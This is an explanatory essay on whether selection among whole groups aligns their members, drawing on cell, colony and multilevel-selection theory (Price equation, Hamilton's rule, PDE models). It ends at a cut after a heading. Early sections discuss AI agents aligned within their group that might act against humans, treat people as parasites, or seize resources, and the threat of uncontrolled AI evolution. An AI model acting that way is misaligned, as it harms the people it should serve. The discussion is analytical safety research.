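# Is selection on whole systems enough to align their parts? Evidence from cells, organisms, colonies, markets and AI agents

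## What the question asks

A 70-kilogram man has about 36 trillion cells of some 400 types, a 60-kilogram woman has about 28 trillion cells, and a ten-year-old child has about 17 trillion (Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023, *The human cell count and size distribution*). Nearly all of these cells work for the body, and only eggs and sperm can leave descendants in the next generation. Their distant ancestors lived alone, and each divided independently. Natural selection produced this change without a designer, and it produced something similar when solitary insects gave rise to colonies of ants and bees in which most members never breed.

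Some people who work on artificial intelligence apply this lesson to groups of AI agents, programs that pursue tasks over many steps and act on one another's output. They reason that if selection on whole bodies aligned their cells, selection on whole groups of agents (copying the groups that do well and deleting the others) should align the agents. *Align to flourish*, the mission statement of the San Francisco start-up Softmax, takes the cells of a body as its model, and co-founder Emmett Shear claims in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup* that the same principles govern an ant colony, a human team and a body. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives a more academic version, applying the theory of selection at several levels to companies where both people and algorithms have some freedom to act and must serve the company's objectives instead of their own narrow ones.

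How far the inference holds depends a good deal on what "selection alone" means and what the agents are supposed to be aligned with. Explaining either requires some vocabulary.

### Selection, levels and individuals

Selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in success. Some bean plants pod earlier than others, and their seed tends to grow into plants that also pod early. If a gardener saves seed only from the earliest plants, the row will pod earlier after some years, although no single plant has changed when it pods. According to *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, a Darwinian process can work with units made of anything, as long as they replicate, pass on variation and undergo selection. People have now created these ingredients in digital systems too. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) take this as the starting point for regulating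 AI that can evolve.

Selection can act on units of different sizes. A whole is a unit that can succeed or fail as one, such as a body, a colony or a firm, and its parts are the units inside it, such as cells, insects, people or agents. The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson (2024), in *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, explains the difference with the board game Monopoly. In an ordinary game, each player tries to bankrupt the others at the table, which leaves almost no room for cooperation. This corresponds to within-group selection, in which some members of a group reproduce more than others in the same group. In a tournament where the trophy goes to the team that develops its real estate fastest, teammates have a strong reason to help each other. This corresponds to between-group selection, in which some groups survive, grow or multiply more than others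 because of how they differ. If the organisers also gave a cash prize to the richest player on each team, both contests would run at once, and each player would have reasons both to help teammates and to compete with them. Biologists call selection at both levels at once multilevel selection.

A flatmate who scrubs the shared kitchen spends her own time and everyone in the flat benefits, so she is a cooperator. One who never cleans is a defector. He is always better off than she is, because he enjoys the same kitchen and keeps his evening free. Yet a flat full of cooperators is a better place to live than a flat full of defectors. Similarly, in biology, defectors leave more offspring than cooperators within each group, while groups with many cooperators leave more offspring than groups with few. Wilson and Wilson (2008), in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, treat the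 total change in a population as the sum of the changes due to selection within groups and selection between them, and note that these often go in different directions.

Occasionally, formerly independent individuals evolve into a new kind of individual, a change called a transition in individuality. When the transition is complete, according to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, the old individuals can replicate only as part of the larger unit, and selection acts on that unit rather than on each of them separately. A beehive comes close to this, because a worker bee cannot found a hive of her own and the colony reproduces by sending out a swarm. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, gives three standard cases: the complex cell, which arose when one single-celled organism engulfed another; the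 many-celled body; and the insect colony with a worker caste.

### Two readings of "alone"

Suppose a developer runs a hundred teams of agents, scores each team on a shared task, deletes the worst teams and makes new ones from the best. On the strict reading of "selection alone", selection among wholes is the only thing that ties a part's success to its whole's. An agent may still spread inside its team at the expense of the others, newcomers may join from anywhere, and nothing stops an agent from gaining by defecting.

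It is easy to depart from the strict reading without noticing. If the developer copies every winning team intact, and agents multiply only along with their team, then an agent can succeed only if its team does. This ties part to whole very strongly, in addition to any differences between teams. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* describes the levels as coming into conflict when the replication of the parts is not fully synchronised with the replication of the collective. A developer who synchronises them has removed the conflict by design, before any selection between teams takes place.

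On the broad reading, any mechanism that selection later built counts as part of selection's effect. This matters because bodies and colonies have many such mechanisms. Transitions in individuality typically involve the evolution of mechanisms that align the interests of the parts, and *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* names three: bottlenecks, policing and a division of labour in reproduction. A bottleneck occurs when each new whole starts from one or a few parts, as an animal starts from a fertilised egg, so that its members are nearly identical. Policing is action that stops parts from gaining by defecting. In many colonies of ants, bees and wasps, for example, workers could lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, but they prevent one another from doing so.

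The same animal can therefore support different answers to the strict and broad questions. Bodies don't prove the strict claim, because nearly all of a body's cells descend from one egg, so the parts were tied to the whole from the start. The answer to the broad question can still be yes, because natural selection alone produced both the egg and the policing.

Even that "yes" needs care, because biologists disagree about the order of events. Jacobus Boomsma, whose account Bourke reviews, argues that there was no conflict to resolve at the origin of either many-celled bodies or colonies with fixed castes. In his view, the founding group was already closed to outside genes, for reasons unrelated to the transition, and its founders had committed to each other for life. Worker policing came afterwards and affected only the later elaboration of social traits. Bourke accepts this for bodies. The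 first bodies formed when daughter cells stayed attached to a single founding cell, so all the cells carried the same genes and none could gain genetically by breaking away. He does not accept it for insect colonies, which begin as families rather than clones, and in which conflict could arise over replacing the founding queen.

If Boomsma is right, or if Bourke is right about bodies, then one of the most important ties between the parts was in place before selection on the new wholes began. Cell division, not competition between bodies, made the cells in the first clumps identical. On the broad reading, selection on wholes can explain what came later, such as the controls on cancer that larger bodies needed, but hardly the condition it started from. A developer who begins today with a mixed group of agents does not have that condition. She can wait to see whether selection between teams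 builds some equivalent, or she can build it in herself, in which case selection and design together aligned the agents.

### Aligned with what?

If selection on whole teams makes agents cooperate, the agents have internal alignment, which means that the parts of a whole behave in ways that serve the whole. Alignment with people is a different property, which an AI system or a group of them has when it behaves as people intend and in their interest. A wolf's cells have excellent internal alignment, but this does not benefit the sheep that the wolf hunts. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026) treats the question of "to whom or to what" the parts of a system should align as a crucial aspect of the problem. This question is easy to overlook when arguing from biology, because there the answer is nearly always the body or the colony.

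Biology also gives a reason for pessimism here. The Monopoly tournament creates teamwork within teams but not between them. Wilson says that selection between real groups can likewise produce impressive cooperation within each group and highly disruptive behaviour towards the others, including warfare. Cooperation between groups would require selection among groups of groups. By the same logic, we should not expect a group of AI agents to cooperate with people outside it unless the group's success depends on how it treats them. A commenter on *Alignment first, intelligence later*, a post about Softmax's ideas, suggested that agents aligned in this organic way might come to see humans as parasites on the greater whole.

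Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, models AI agents that farm hops or barley, trade with each other to make beer, and then decide how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in taking over vacant farms. A farm's chance of acquiring a vacant one is proportional to what it invests, so an agent that sends half its beer to humans has half the chance of an equally productive agent that sends none. This is the familiar problem of a cooperator among defectors, but Chassang points out that the usual solution fails here. In a well-known model of human societies by Robert Boyd and colleagues, punishing defectors puts the punisher at a disadvantage, but the habit can spread because it sustains cooperation that strengthens the group against other groups. Sending beer to humans weakens both the individual agent and its group, even if every agent in the group is generous. Selection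 within groups and selection between groups therefore both work against generosity to humans, and stronger selection on whole groups would make the problem worse. Chassang's remedy is for agents to refuse to trade with selfish partners, so that an agent's success depends on its generosity.

People can also make selection favour alignment, according to the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), if they direct their help towards the AI systems that serve them. In the model, an aligned system gives up some of its own replication to serve humans. If people reward and restore aligned and self-directed systems alike, selection never favours alignment, because only the aligned systems make that sacrifice. Much then depends on who decides what counts as success. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria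 and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Breeders can at least try to make service to people a condition of survival, although they will then select for whatever their test measures. How close AI is to a dangerous form of the ecosystem scenario is disputed. *Reply to Boudry* (2026), also by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, defends their warning against a critic who agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how near it is.

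### From the good of the group to Williams' rule

Biologists have argued about selection on wholes since Darwin, who wrote in 1871 that high moral standards give a man little or no advantage over others in his tribe but give the tribe an immense advantage over other tribes. Many of his successors assumed, without his reasoning, that animals behave for the good of the group or the species. The best known is V. C. Wynne-Edwards, who proposed in a 1962 book that animals monitor their own numbers and hold back from breeding so as not to exhaust their food. But an animal that ignores the signal and breeds at full speed leaves more offspring than its restrained neighbours. Wynne-Edwards knew this, as Wilson and Wilson acknowledge. He assumed that selection between groups would usually outweigh selection within them, and interpreted a vast array of behaviour accordingly without weighing the two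 levels in any particular case.

George C. Williams attacked this habit in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), making two claims that later readers often confused. In theory, he argued, only selection between groups can explain an adaptation of the group, and selection among the members will tend to oppose it. He also made the empirical claim that selection between groups is almost always too weak to matter. For decades afterwards, students learned that group selection was possible in principle but that they could ignore it in practice. Williams used "group" to mean something other than a family, with members who need not be closely related. This restriction matters for the inference from bodies to AI, because a body grown from one egg is not a group in his sense, and so the success of bodies does not count against him.

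Wilson, who spent much of his career defending group selection against Williams's followers, now calls the theoretical claim Williams' rule. Its simple form is "Group-level adaptations require a process of group-level selection." The general form covers any number of levels, from genes to ecosystems. Adaptation at a level requires selection at that level, and it "tends to be undermined by selection at lower levels". Wilson's example is beavers. Their dams may well increase the variety of species in a landscape, but protection from predators on land is enough to explain why beavers build them. To claim that the ecosystem evolved to be diverse, one would have to show that selection among whole beaver ecosystems was strong enough to outweigh opposing selection at lower levels. Likewise, the fact that a team of AI agents works well together does not show that selection among teams made it do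 so.

Wilson thinks Williams was wrong on the empirical claim, and a recent literature survey, *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026), states the same conclusion in its title. Many biologists who study behaviour remain unconvinced and prefer to explain cooperation through relatedness, the statistical measure of how much more alike group members are than random members of the population. Wilson regards the two approaches as different ways of accounting for the same causes.

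Neither side in that argument holds that selection on wholes guarantees cooperation among the parts. Under Williams' rule, such selection is necessary for adaptations of the whole, but the inference from cells to AI agents relies on it being sufficient. According to Wilson, a system becomes an adaptive unit only when selection on the system is strong enough to counteract disruptive selection inside it, and whether it is strong enough has to be worked out case by case.

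## How selection divides between groups and their members

In the early 1970s George Price published an equation that splits the change in a trait into two parts, one from selection between groups and one from selection within them, so that the two can be compared. Biologists on both sides of the argument about group selection accept the equation. A small invented population shows how it works.

### A worked example

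Two groups have 100 members each. Group A contains 80 cooperators and 20 defectors, and group B contains 20 cooperators and 80 defectors. Individuals reproduce by copying themselves, and they leave more offspring when more of their group cooperates. A defector leaves 1 + 3x offspring, where x is the share of cooperators in its group. A cooperator in the same group leaves 0.5 fewer because it cooperates.

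| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.54 |
| Offspring per defector | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
| Cooperators after | 232 of 300 (77.3%) | 22 of 150 (14.7%) | 254 of 450 (56.4%) |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises overall, because group A, which had many cooperators, leaves twice as many offspring as group B. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* works out how it relates to selection at several levels.

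### The Price equation

Let p be the share of cooperators in a group and w the average number of offspring its members leave. Let P and W be the same quantities for the whole population. The groups start at equal size, so each contributes to the next generation in proportion to its w. The new overall share of cooperators is therefore the average of w times the group's new share, divided by W. A group's new share is its old share p plus the change Δp that happened inside it. Separating those two pieces and subtracting the old overall share gives the Price equation:

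W × ΔP = Cov(w, p) + E(w × Δp)

Cov(w, p) is the covariance of w and p across groups, which is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. E is the average over groups. *The Price equation program* (2018) interprets the first term as the change caused by selection between groups, and the second as the change caused by selection between individuals within groups.

In the example, W is 2.25. Group A is 0.3 above the average in its share of cooperators and 0.75 above it in offspring, and group B is below by the same amounts. Both products are 0.225, so the between-group term is +0.225. The within-group products are 3 × −0.0267 for group A and 1.5 × −0.0533 for group B. Both are −0.08, so the within-group term, their average, is also −0.08. The two terms sum to 0.145, and dividing by 2.25 gives 0.064, the rise in the share of cooperators from 50% to 56.4%.

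More generally, the second term measures how far offspring differ from their parents for any reason, including mutation. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) uses this broader meaning to connect group selection with the rest of evolutionary theory. In this view, selection inside a group is an error in the group's heredity. Group A was 80% cooperators, but its descendants are only 77.3% cooperators, just as a mutating gene produces some copies that differ from it. The error accumulates if members go through many rounds of selection for each round of selection between groups.

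### What happens if the groups never re-form

If the two groups continue under the same rules, without mixing or splitting, the overall share of cooperators rises to 62.2% in the second generation and 65.0% in the third. It then falls to 64.7% in the fourth generation, below half by the eighth, and about 0.5% by the twentieth. Once cooperators are rare, each leaves only about half an offspring on average, so their number also shrinks until none are left.

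Defectors were gaining inside group A the whole time, but at first group A's rapid growth hid this. By the third generation, group A made up 91% of the population, so it could gain little more by outgrowing group B. Selection between groups depends on variation between them, and group A's growth had removed most of that variation.

Cooperation lasts only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups. Wilson and Wilson accept that altruists disappear from every group that lasts long enough, but they cite simulations in which selection between groups remained a significant force even when 10 or 15 generations passed between rounds of dispersal.

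### How different the groups must be

The example also gives an exact condition for cooperation to increase in a single generation. Call the benefit b (here 3) and the cost c (here 0.5). A group's average number of offspring rises by b − c as its share of cooperators goes from zero to one, because cooperators bring both the benefit and the cost. The between-group term is therefore b − c times the variance between groups, a measure of how much their shares of cooperators differ. That is 2.5 × 0.09, or 0.225. Inside each group, cooperators leave c fewer offspring than defectors, so the within-group term is −c times the average variance within groups, or −0.5 × 0.16. Cooperation increases when

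(b − c) × variance between groups > c × variance within groups

Adding c times the variance between groups to both sides leaves b times that variance on the left and c times the total variance on the right. Dividing by the total variance then gives

r × b > c

where r is the between-group share of the total variance. In the example, r is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, and 0.36 × 3 = 1.08, comfortably more than 0.5. The threshold for r is 0.5 / 3, or one-sixth.

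Small changes in the groups can therefore reverse the result. If the groups had started with 70 and 30 cooperators, r would have been 0.16, just under the threshold, and cooperation would have fallen from 50% to 49.8%. If the whole population had been pooled and divided at random into groups of 100, only about 1% of the variance would have been between groups, far too little for cooperation to spread. If every member of a group is instead a copy of one founder, r is 1, selection has no variation within groups to act on, and any benefit larger than the cost is enough. This is why a bottleneck, such as the fertilised egg, strongly favours cooperation.

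The condition also assumes that a better group leaves more offspring. If limited space allowed each group only 100 offspring, group A's advantage would vanish and cooperation would fall to 46%, even though r would still be 0.36. Frank makes the same point with a model in which members compete for shares of their group's resources and waste some of those resources by competing. The two levels of selection balance when competitiveness is 1 − r, on a scale from 0 to 1. When outside limits make a group's output depend less on how its members behave, the balance shifts towards all-out competition. So a developer who selects among teams of agents needs teams that differ in how cooperative they are, and a copying method that lets those differences affect how many copies each team gets.

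### Hamilton's rule

The condition r × b > c is Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964. Here b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and r is their relatedness. Allen (2025) explains in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that an animal that saves a close relative may also save copies of the genes that made it helpful. Biologists call selection for this kind of help kin selection.

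Hamilton's reasoning starts from individuals, and it gives the same answer in the example. The average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators, and the average defector in a group with 32%. The difference, 0.36, is r. A cooperator therefore gets 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 more offspring than a defector from the company it keeps, and pays 0.5 for cooperating. That leaves it 0.58 ahead, which is the difference between 2.54 and 1.96 in the table. Multiplying 0.58 by the total variance, 0.25, gives 0.145, exactly the sum of Price's two terms. (The benefit of 3 includes the 0.03 that a cooperator provides to itself. Counting only the other 99 members changes r, b and c slightly but leaves the 0.58 the same.)

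*The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* derives the general version of the rule using regression, a method of fitting a line to data. The regression estimates how an individual's fitness depends on its own genes, holding its social partners' genes fixed, and on its partners' genes, holding its own fixed. Putting the two estimates into the Price equation gives Hamilton's rule.

This derivation does not require the members of a group to be family. Hamilton at first measured r by descent, but according to Wilson and Wilson, Price's work persuaded him that any positive association between carriers of cooperative genes was enough. Family is one common source of such an association. With the costs and benefits in the example, groups of full siblings (r = 1/2) would pass the threshold, but groups of first cousins (r = 1/8) would not. In microbes, experimenters can vary relatedness directly.

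### One process or two?

Hamilton's admirers first presented kin selection as an alternative to group selection, which probably helped to polarise the field, according to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*. Many theorists now think the two were never competing explanations. *Price's equation made clear* argues that both follow from the same mathematics and are different ways of describing one process, and that the long debate was "largely over nothing". *Controversy in Evolutionary Theory* (2018) quotes the general claim that, in any population divided into groups, Hamilton's condition holds if and only if selection between groups outweighs selection within them. The best argument for this view is arithmetic like the example above, where both methods gave 0.145 and no count of offspring could favour one over the other.

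Some researchers still resist merging kin selection and group selection. Mary Jane West-Eberhard, quoted second-hand in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013), objected that kin selection is group selection only in a trivial sense, because an individual's offspring are also a group and ordinary selection would therefore count as group selection too. Others added that kin selection can work in a population spread evenly over a landscape, where there are no groups to select. The paper notes that Hamilton never separated kin selection from the analysis of levels of selection, and concludes that the controversy will always depend on how people choose to use words.

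The economist Matthijs van Veelen raises a more serious challenge. In *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, van Veelen (2020) rejects the claims that all group selection is kin selection and that Hamilton's rule always predicts the right direction of change. According to *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025), the rule always gets the direction right if b and c are regression coefficients, but it can go wrong if they are the effects of an individual's behaving differently.

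The difference matters when the benefits of cooperation depend on who else cooperates. Suppose two partners each gain 2 from a job if both work on it, but each one who works loses 1, whether or not the other works. With a relatedness of one-quarter, a worker's chance of having a working partner is one-quarter plus three-quarters of the share of workers in the population. So working spreads only if more than a third of the population already works. The classical rule can reproduce this result, but only if the values of b and c change as workers become more common. A rule with a separate term for joint work doesn't need that adjustment. Van Veelen argues that biologists should find out how benefits combine and choose the rule to match.

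His argument shows that a correct prediction is weak evidence of a correct account of the causes. It doesn't undermine the equivalence in the two-group example, where the effects simply add up. The dispute continues. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) defend Hamilton's approach against critics who want it replaced in textbooks, and argue that the problems those critics report rest on misunderstanding.

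People who accept the mathematical equivalence can still disagree about when a trait counts as an adaptation of the group. Clarke, in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, compares two views. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson require selection between groups to supply more than half of the total force of selection. Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen require selection within the group to be absent or negligible, because otherwise the parts do not all serve one purpose. Cooperation in the example meets Sober and Wilson's requirement, since the between-group term is 74% of the two terms' combined size, but not Gardner and Grafen's, because defectors still gain inside both groups.

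How much one can credit to selection on wholes depends on how one defines a group adaptation. Sober and Wilson regard policing as a group adaptation when it puts those who do it at a disadvantage, because it can then spread only through selection between groups. Gardner and Grafen reply that there are no group adaptations until policing, or something equivalent, has stopped competition inside the group. Clarke notes that policing has to come first only under Gardner and Grafen's definition. Neither definition can settle the factual question of whether selection between groups was ever strong enough to produce policing while cheats were still prospering.

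### Two ways to count a group's success

So far a group's success has meant the number of offspring its members leave, but it can also mean the number of new groups the group founds. Biologists and philosophers call selection on the first kind of success multilevel selection 1 (MLS1) and selection on the second multilevel selection 2 (MLS2). John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler drew this distinction in 1988, and the philosopher Samir Okasha made it central to his book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006).

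The two counts can rank groups differently. Suppose group A's 300 offspring stay together in one group, while group B's 150 split into three groups of 50. Group A did twice as well by the first count, but group B did three times as well by the second. The second count seems more natural for bodies, because an elephant is fitter for having more calves than its neighbour, not for having more cells. Michod, in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, describes the evolution of bodies as a passage from the first kind of selection to the second. At first, the success of a clump of cells is just the average success of its cells. Later, clumps reproduce as units, and their success is no longer that average.

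Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, doubts that there are really two kinds of selection here. Groups can't grow without limit, so a type that keeps producing more members than its rivals must eventually form more groups too, and counting members and counting groups must give the same result in the long run. He thinks any apparent disagreement probably comes from a convention about what to measure, sometimes in different environments.

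His argument is persuasive for the long run, but it depends on a limit to group size, and a breeder may select groups long before that limit matters. A developer who rewards teams for how many agents they spawn is using the first count, and may well end up with different agents than a developer who uses the second by copying the winning teams whole.

### What the equation leaves open about causes

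The Price equation is an accounting identity that holds for any two generations, whatever caused the change between them. A positive between-group term therefore does not prove that living in groups made any difference.

Michod uses George Williams's example of a herd of fast deer. Suppose a fast deer leaves two fawns and a slow deer leaves one, regardless of which herd it is in, and that one herd happens to be 80% fast and another 20%. The fast herd leaves more fawns, so the between-group term is positive, and it makes up 36% of the total because r is the same as before. Yet no deer has helped or harmed another.

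One remedy is to estimate the group's effect separately. *Multi-Level Selection in Biology* (Ellis 2013) describes Okasha's version, in which an individual's fitness depends on its own trait and its group's trait. For the deer, the group's effect is zero. For the cooperators, an individual's own cooperation has an effect of −0.5 and its group's share of cooperators has an effect of +3. These are the actual cost and benefit. Bourrat thinks that neither this method nor Price's isolates levels of selection that can vary independently. In the cooperation example, doubling the cost to 1 doubles Price's within-group term to −0.16, but it also cuts the between-group term from 0.225 to 0.18, because the cost makes cooperative groups less productive.

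Michod prefers to ask how well a part would do if it left the group. A fast deer would do just as well without its herd, while a liver cell thrives inside the body but would soon die outside it. In his models, only selection on groups can lower how well a part would do alone, so he uses the size of that drop to measure how far a group has become an individual. He acknowledges that the method needs more work.

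A regression can also mislead if it assumes the wrong shape for the relationship between genes and fitness. Van Veelen simulated a population in which the expected number of offspring was 1 plus the square of a genetic score, so the true linear effect of the score was zero. A straight-line fit gave a linear effect of 0.984, yet the two sides of the Price equation were still exactly equal.

Finally, the equation covers one generation at a time. Applying it to the next generation requires knowing how the offspring form new groups. In the two-group example, cooperation will vanish if the groups never re-form, but one cannot predict this from the first generation's figures of +0.225 and −0.08 alone.

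## How strong selection between groups must be

Cooperation dies out in the two-group example because nothing renews the differences between the groups. But groups can also multiply, split and die out, so cooperative groups may replace others faster than defectors spread inside them. Models of these competing processes show how strong selection between groups must be for cooperation to last, and what such selection cannot achieve however strong it is.

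### Groups that grow and split

*Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) models a population divided into m groups. Members play a game with others in their group, and those with higher payoffs reproduce faster. Their offspring stay in the group. When a group reaches its maximum size n, it sometimes splits in two, and a randomly chosen group dies to make room. If it doesn't split, one of its members dies instead. Cooperative groups split more often because their members reproduce faster, so selection between groups arises without any explicit comparison of groups.

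With b and c again the benefit and cost of cooperating, and if groups rarely split and payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > 1 + n/m

With ten groups, the benefit must be more than twice the cost if each group has up to ten members, and more than six times the cost if each has up to 50.

Group size matters because a single cooperator has to win two contests before its descendants make up the whole population. First they must replace everyone else in their own group, where cooperating is a handicap and a larger group means more steps to survive. Then their group must replace all the others, where cooperating is an advantage and a larger number of groups gives the advantage more time to tell. (The formula is an approximation for large numbers. Working through the steps exactly with ten groups gives somewhat higher thresholds, 2.25 and 7.25.)

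"Favours" here means only that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than it would be if cooperating made no difference. In a population of 100, that baseline chance is 1%, and the cooperator's chance is slightly higher. Most lone cooperators still die out, and the few that succeed win the first contest by luck.

### Groups too large for luck

A second family of models leaves out chance. In Shishi Luo's 2014 model, defectors reproduce faster than cooperators by a fixed margin, and groups reproduce in proportion to their share of cooperators. *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Cooney 2018) replaces these fixed rates with payoffs from a game. Each group copies itself exactly, at a rate that rises with its members' average payoff, and each copy replaces a random group.

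With infinitely many groups of infinite size, chance averages out. A single curve u(x) then describes the population by showing how common groups with each share x of cooperators are. It changes over time t according to

∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x [x(1 − x) π(x) u] + λ [G(x) − Ḡ] u

The first term represents competition within groups. Here π(x) is how much more a defector earns than a cooperator in the same group, and as long as it is positive, every mixed group drifts towards defection. The second term represents competition between groups. G(x) is a group's average payoff and Ḡ is the average over all groups, so groups that earn more than Ḡ become more common.

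λ is the strength of selection between groups relative to selection within them. It depends on how often groups reproduce compared with individuals, and on how strongly payoffs affect reproduction at each level. If payoffs affect both levels equally, λ = 3 means a group copies itself about three times in the time a member takes to reproduce once. That rate would be hard for most living things to reach. An animal's cells divide many times for each offspring the animal has, so λ would be far below 1 unless payoffs affected reproduction much more in animals than in cells.

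Whether cooperation survives depends on the groups closest to full cooperation, because defectors are already spreading in all the others. *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (Cooney and Mori, 2021) uses a number θ to measure how rare these groups are at the start. If every mix of cooperators and defectors is equally common, 1% of groups have at least 99% cooperators, 0.1% have at least 99.9%, and θ is 1. If those shares are instead 0.01% and 0.0001% of groups, θ is 2.

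Copying makes these nearly pure groups multiply at rate λG(1), where G(1) is the payoff of a group made up entirely of cooperators. Meanwhile, the few defectors inside them are spreading, and this removes groups from the top of the range at rate θπ(1). All-defector groups multiply at rate λG(0) and have nothing to lose. Cooperation survives if λG(1) − θπ(1) is greater than λG(0), which means that λ must exceed the threshold

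λ* = θπ(1) / (G(1) − G(0))

The threshold is high when defecting in a cooperative group is very tempting, when nearly pure groups are rare, or when cooperative groups do only slightly better than groups of defectors. Below it, defectors take over everywhere. Above it, and provided θ is well defined and greater than zero, the population settles into a stable spread of compositions with an average payoff of

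(λ*/λ) G(0) + (1 − λ*/λ) G(1)

Cooney had found the same threshold and average for a special family of games, and Cooney and Mori proved that both hold for a much wider class.

### The shadow of lower-level selection

As λ grows, the average payoff approaches G(1) but never exceeds it. This limit is harmless if all-cooperator groups do best, but sometimes a group does better with a few defectors. Cooney cites a yeast experiment in which cooperators make an enzyme that breaks down sugar and cheaters eat the sugar without making the enzyme. Under some conditions, mixed groups grew best.

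A Prisoner's Dilemma can have this property too. Let two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 0.5 and the defector 4.5. Defecting always pays the individual more, but a mixed pair earns 5 in total, while two cooperators earn only 4. A group's average payoff is

G(x) = 1 + 3x − 2x²

which is highest, at 2.125, when 75% of the members cooperate. All-cooperator groups earn 2 and all-defector groups earn 1. A defector surrounded by cooperators earns 2.5 more than they do, so λ* is 2.5θ.

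| Strength of selection between groups (λ) | Average payoff if θ = 1 | Average payoff if θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 1.95 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2 |

Even unlimited selection between groups leaves the population's average payoff at 2, below the best groups' 2.125. The most common groups have only 50% cooperators, which is far from the best mix. Cooney and Mori call this limit the "shadow of lower-level selection".

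The 75% groups flourish for a while but do not take over, even when groups reproduce quickly. Their members keep competing, so these groups and all their copies fall to 74%, 73% and lower, and nothing in the model moves a group back up. New 75% groups can only come from groups that used to be more cooperative, so in the long run every surviving line of groups must have started very close to full cooperation. Change is slowest there because there are so few defectors to multiply. A line therefore spends a very long time with a payoff of about 2 and passes through the higher-payoff middle comparatively quickly, so its long-run growth reflects a payoff of 2.

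The same reasoning explains why groups accumulate at 50% cooperation. The population average is 2, so a line of groups grows while its payoff is above 2 and shrinks once it falls below. As cooperation in the line declines from 100%, its payoff rises from 2 to 2.125 at 75%, then falls back to 2 at 50%, where the number of groups in the line peaks.

The shortfall grows as the best mix moves away from full cooperation. In games like this one, where G is a parabola, the most common groups under unlimited selection are twice as far from full cooperation as the best groups. If the best mix is 90% cooperators, the most common groups have 80%, and if it is 60%, they have 20%.

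If the best mix is half and half, cooperation fails entirely. Suppose two cooperators earn only 1 each in the game above, so that G(x) becomes 1 + 3x − 3x². (The game is then no longer strictly a Prisoner's Dilemma.) Groups with an even mix earn 1.75, but all-cooperator groups now earn 1, the same as all-defector groups. Defectors still spread within groups made up almost entirely of cooperators, and all-cooperator groups have no advantage over all-defector groups to offset this. The formula for λ* divides by zero, and no strength of selection between groups is enough to sustain cooperation. The population ends up earning 1, although an even mix would earn 75% more.

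The shadow also appears in games where cooperators do better. In the Hawk-Dove game, defecting is the better reply to a cooperator and cooperating is the better reply to a defector, so competition within groups leads to a stable mixture of the two. In the versions Cooney solved, half the mixture are cooperators. Selection between groups can't lower that share, and it again has to exceed a threshold to raise it. When the best groups contain some defectors, the most common groups still have fewer cooperators than the best ones.

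### Changing the game inside the group

The threshold is proportional to π(1), the temptation to defect in a cooperative group, so anything that reduces this temptation makes selection between groups more effective. Assortment is one way to reduce it. Suppose that a quarter of each member's encounters are with its own type and the rest are random. A defector among cooperators then sometimes meets another defector and earns 1 instead of 4.5, so its average advantage falls from 2.5 to 1.625, and λ* falls from 2.5θ to 1.625θ.

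Assortment also reduces the shortfall, because it makes the profitable mixed pairs rarer. In the same example, the best mix rises from 75% to 83% cooperators, and the most common groups under unlimited selection between groups rise from 50% to 67% cooperators. If half of all encounters are with one's own type, all-cooperator groups do best and the shortfall disappears.

Reciprocity can go further and make defectors earn less than cooperators in a cooperative group. If partners meet five times on average and cooperators copy their partner's last move, a defector who meets a cooperator earns 4.5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, which averages 1.7 per round. Cooperators earn 2 per round with each other. Competition within groups then preserves full cooperation where it is already established, but it also preserves full defection.

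Alexiou and Cooney (2025), in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, show that when full cooperation is stable inside a group and also best for the group, any amount of competition between groups in their model brings the whole population to full cooperation. Selection between groups then only has to spread an arrangement that is already stable, rather than constantly hold back defectors in every group.

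Alexiou and Cooney mainly wanted to test whether the shadow depends on how groups compete. In Cooney's earlier model, a group's rate of copying depends only on its own composition. Human groups often compete by direct conflict, where the outcome also depends on the opponent, as in Robert Boyd and colleagues' model of punishment. Alexiou and Cooney therefore let groups meet in pairs, and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. They proved that defectors take over when these contests are too weak or too rare. For contests above that threshold, they conjecture from their formulas and simulations that the average payoff still cannot exceed that of an all-cooperator group, even with unlimited selection between groups. This result makes it less likely that the shadow is an artifact of one model.

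### When defectors help

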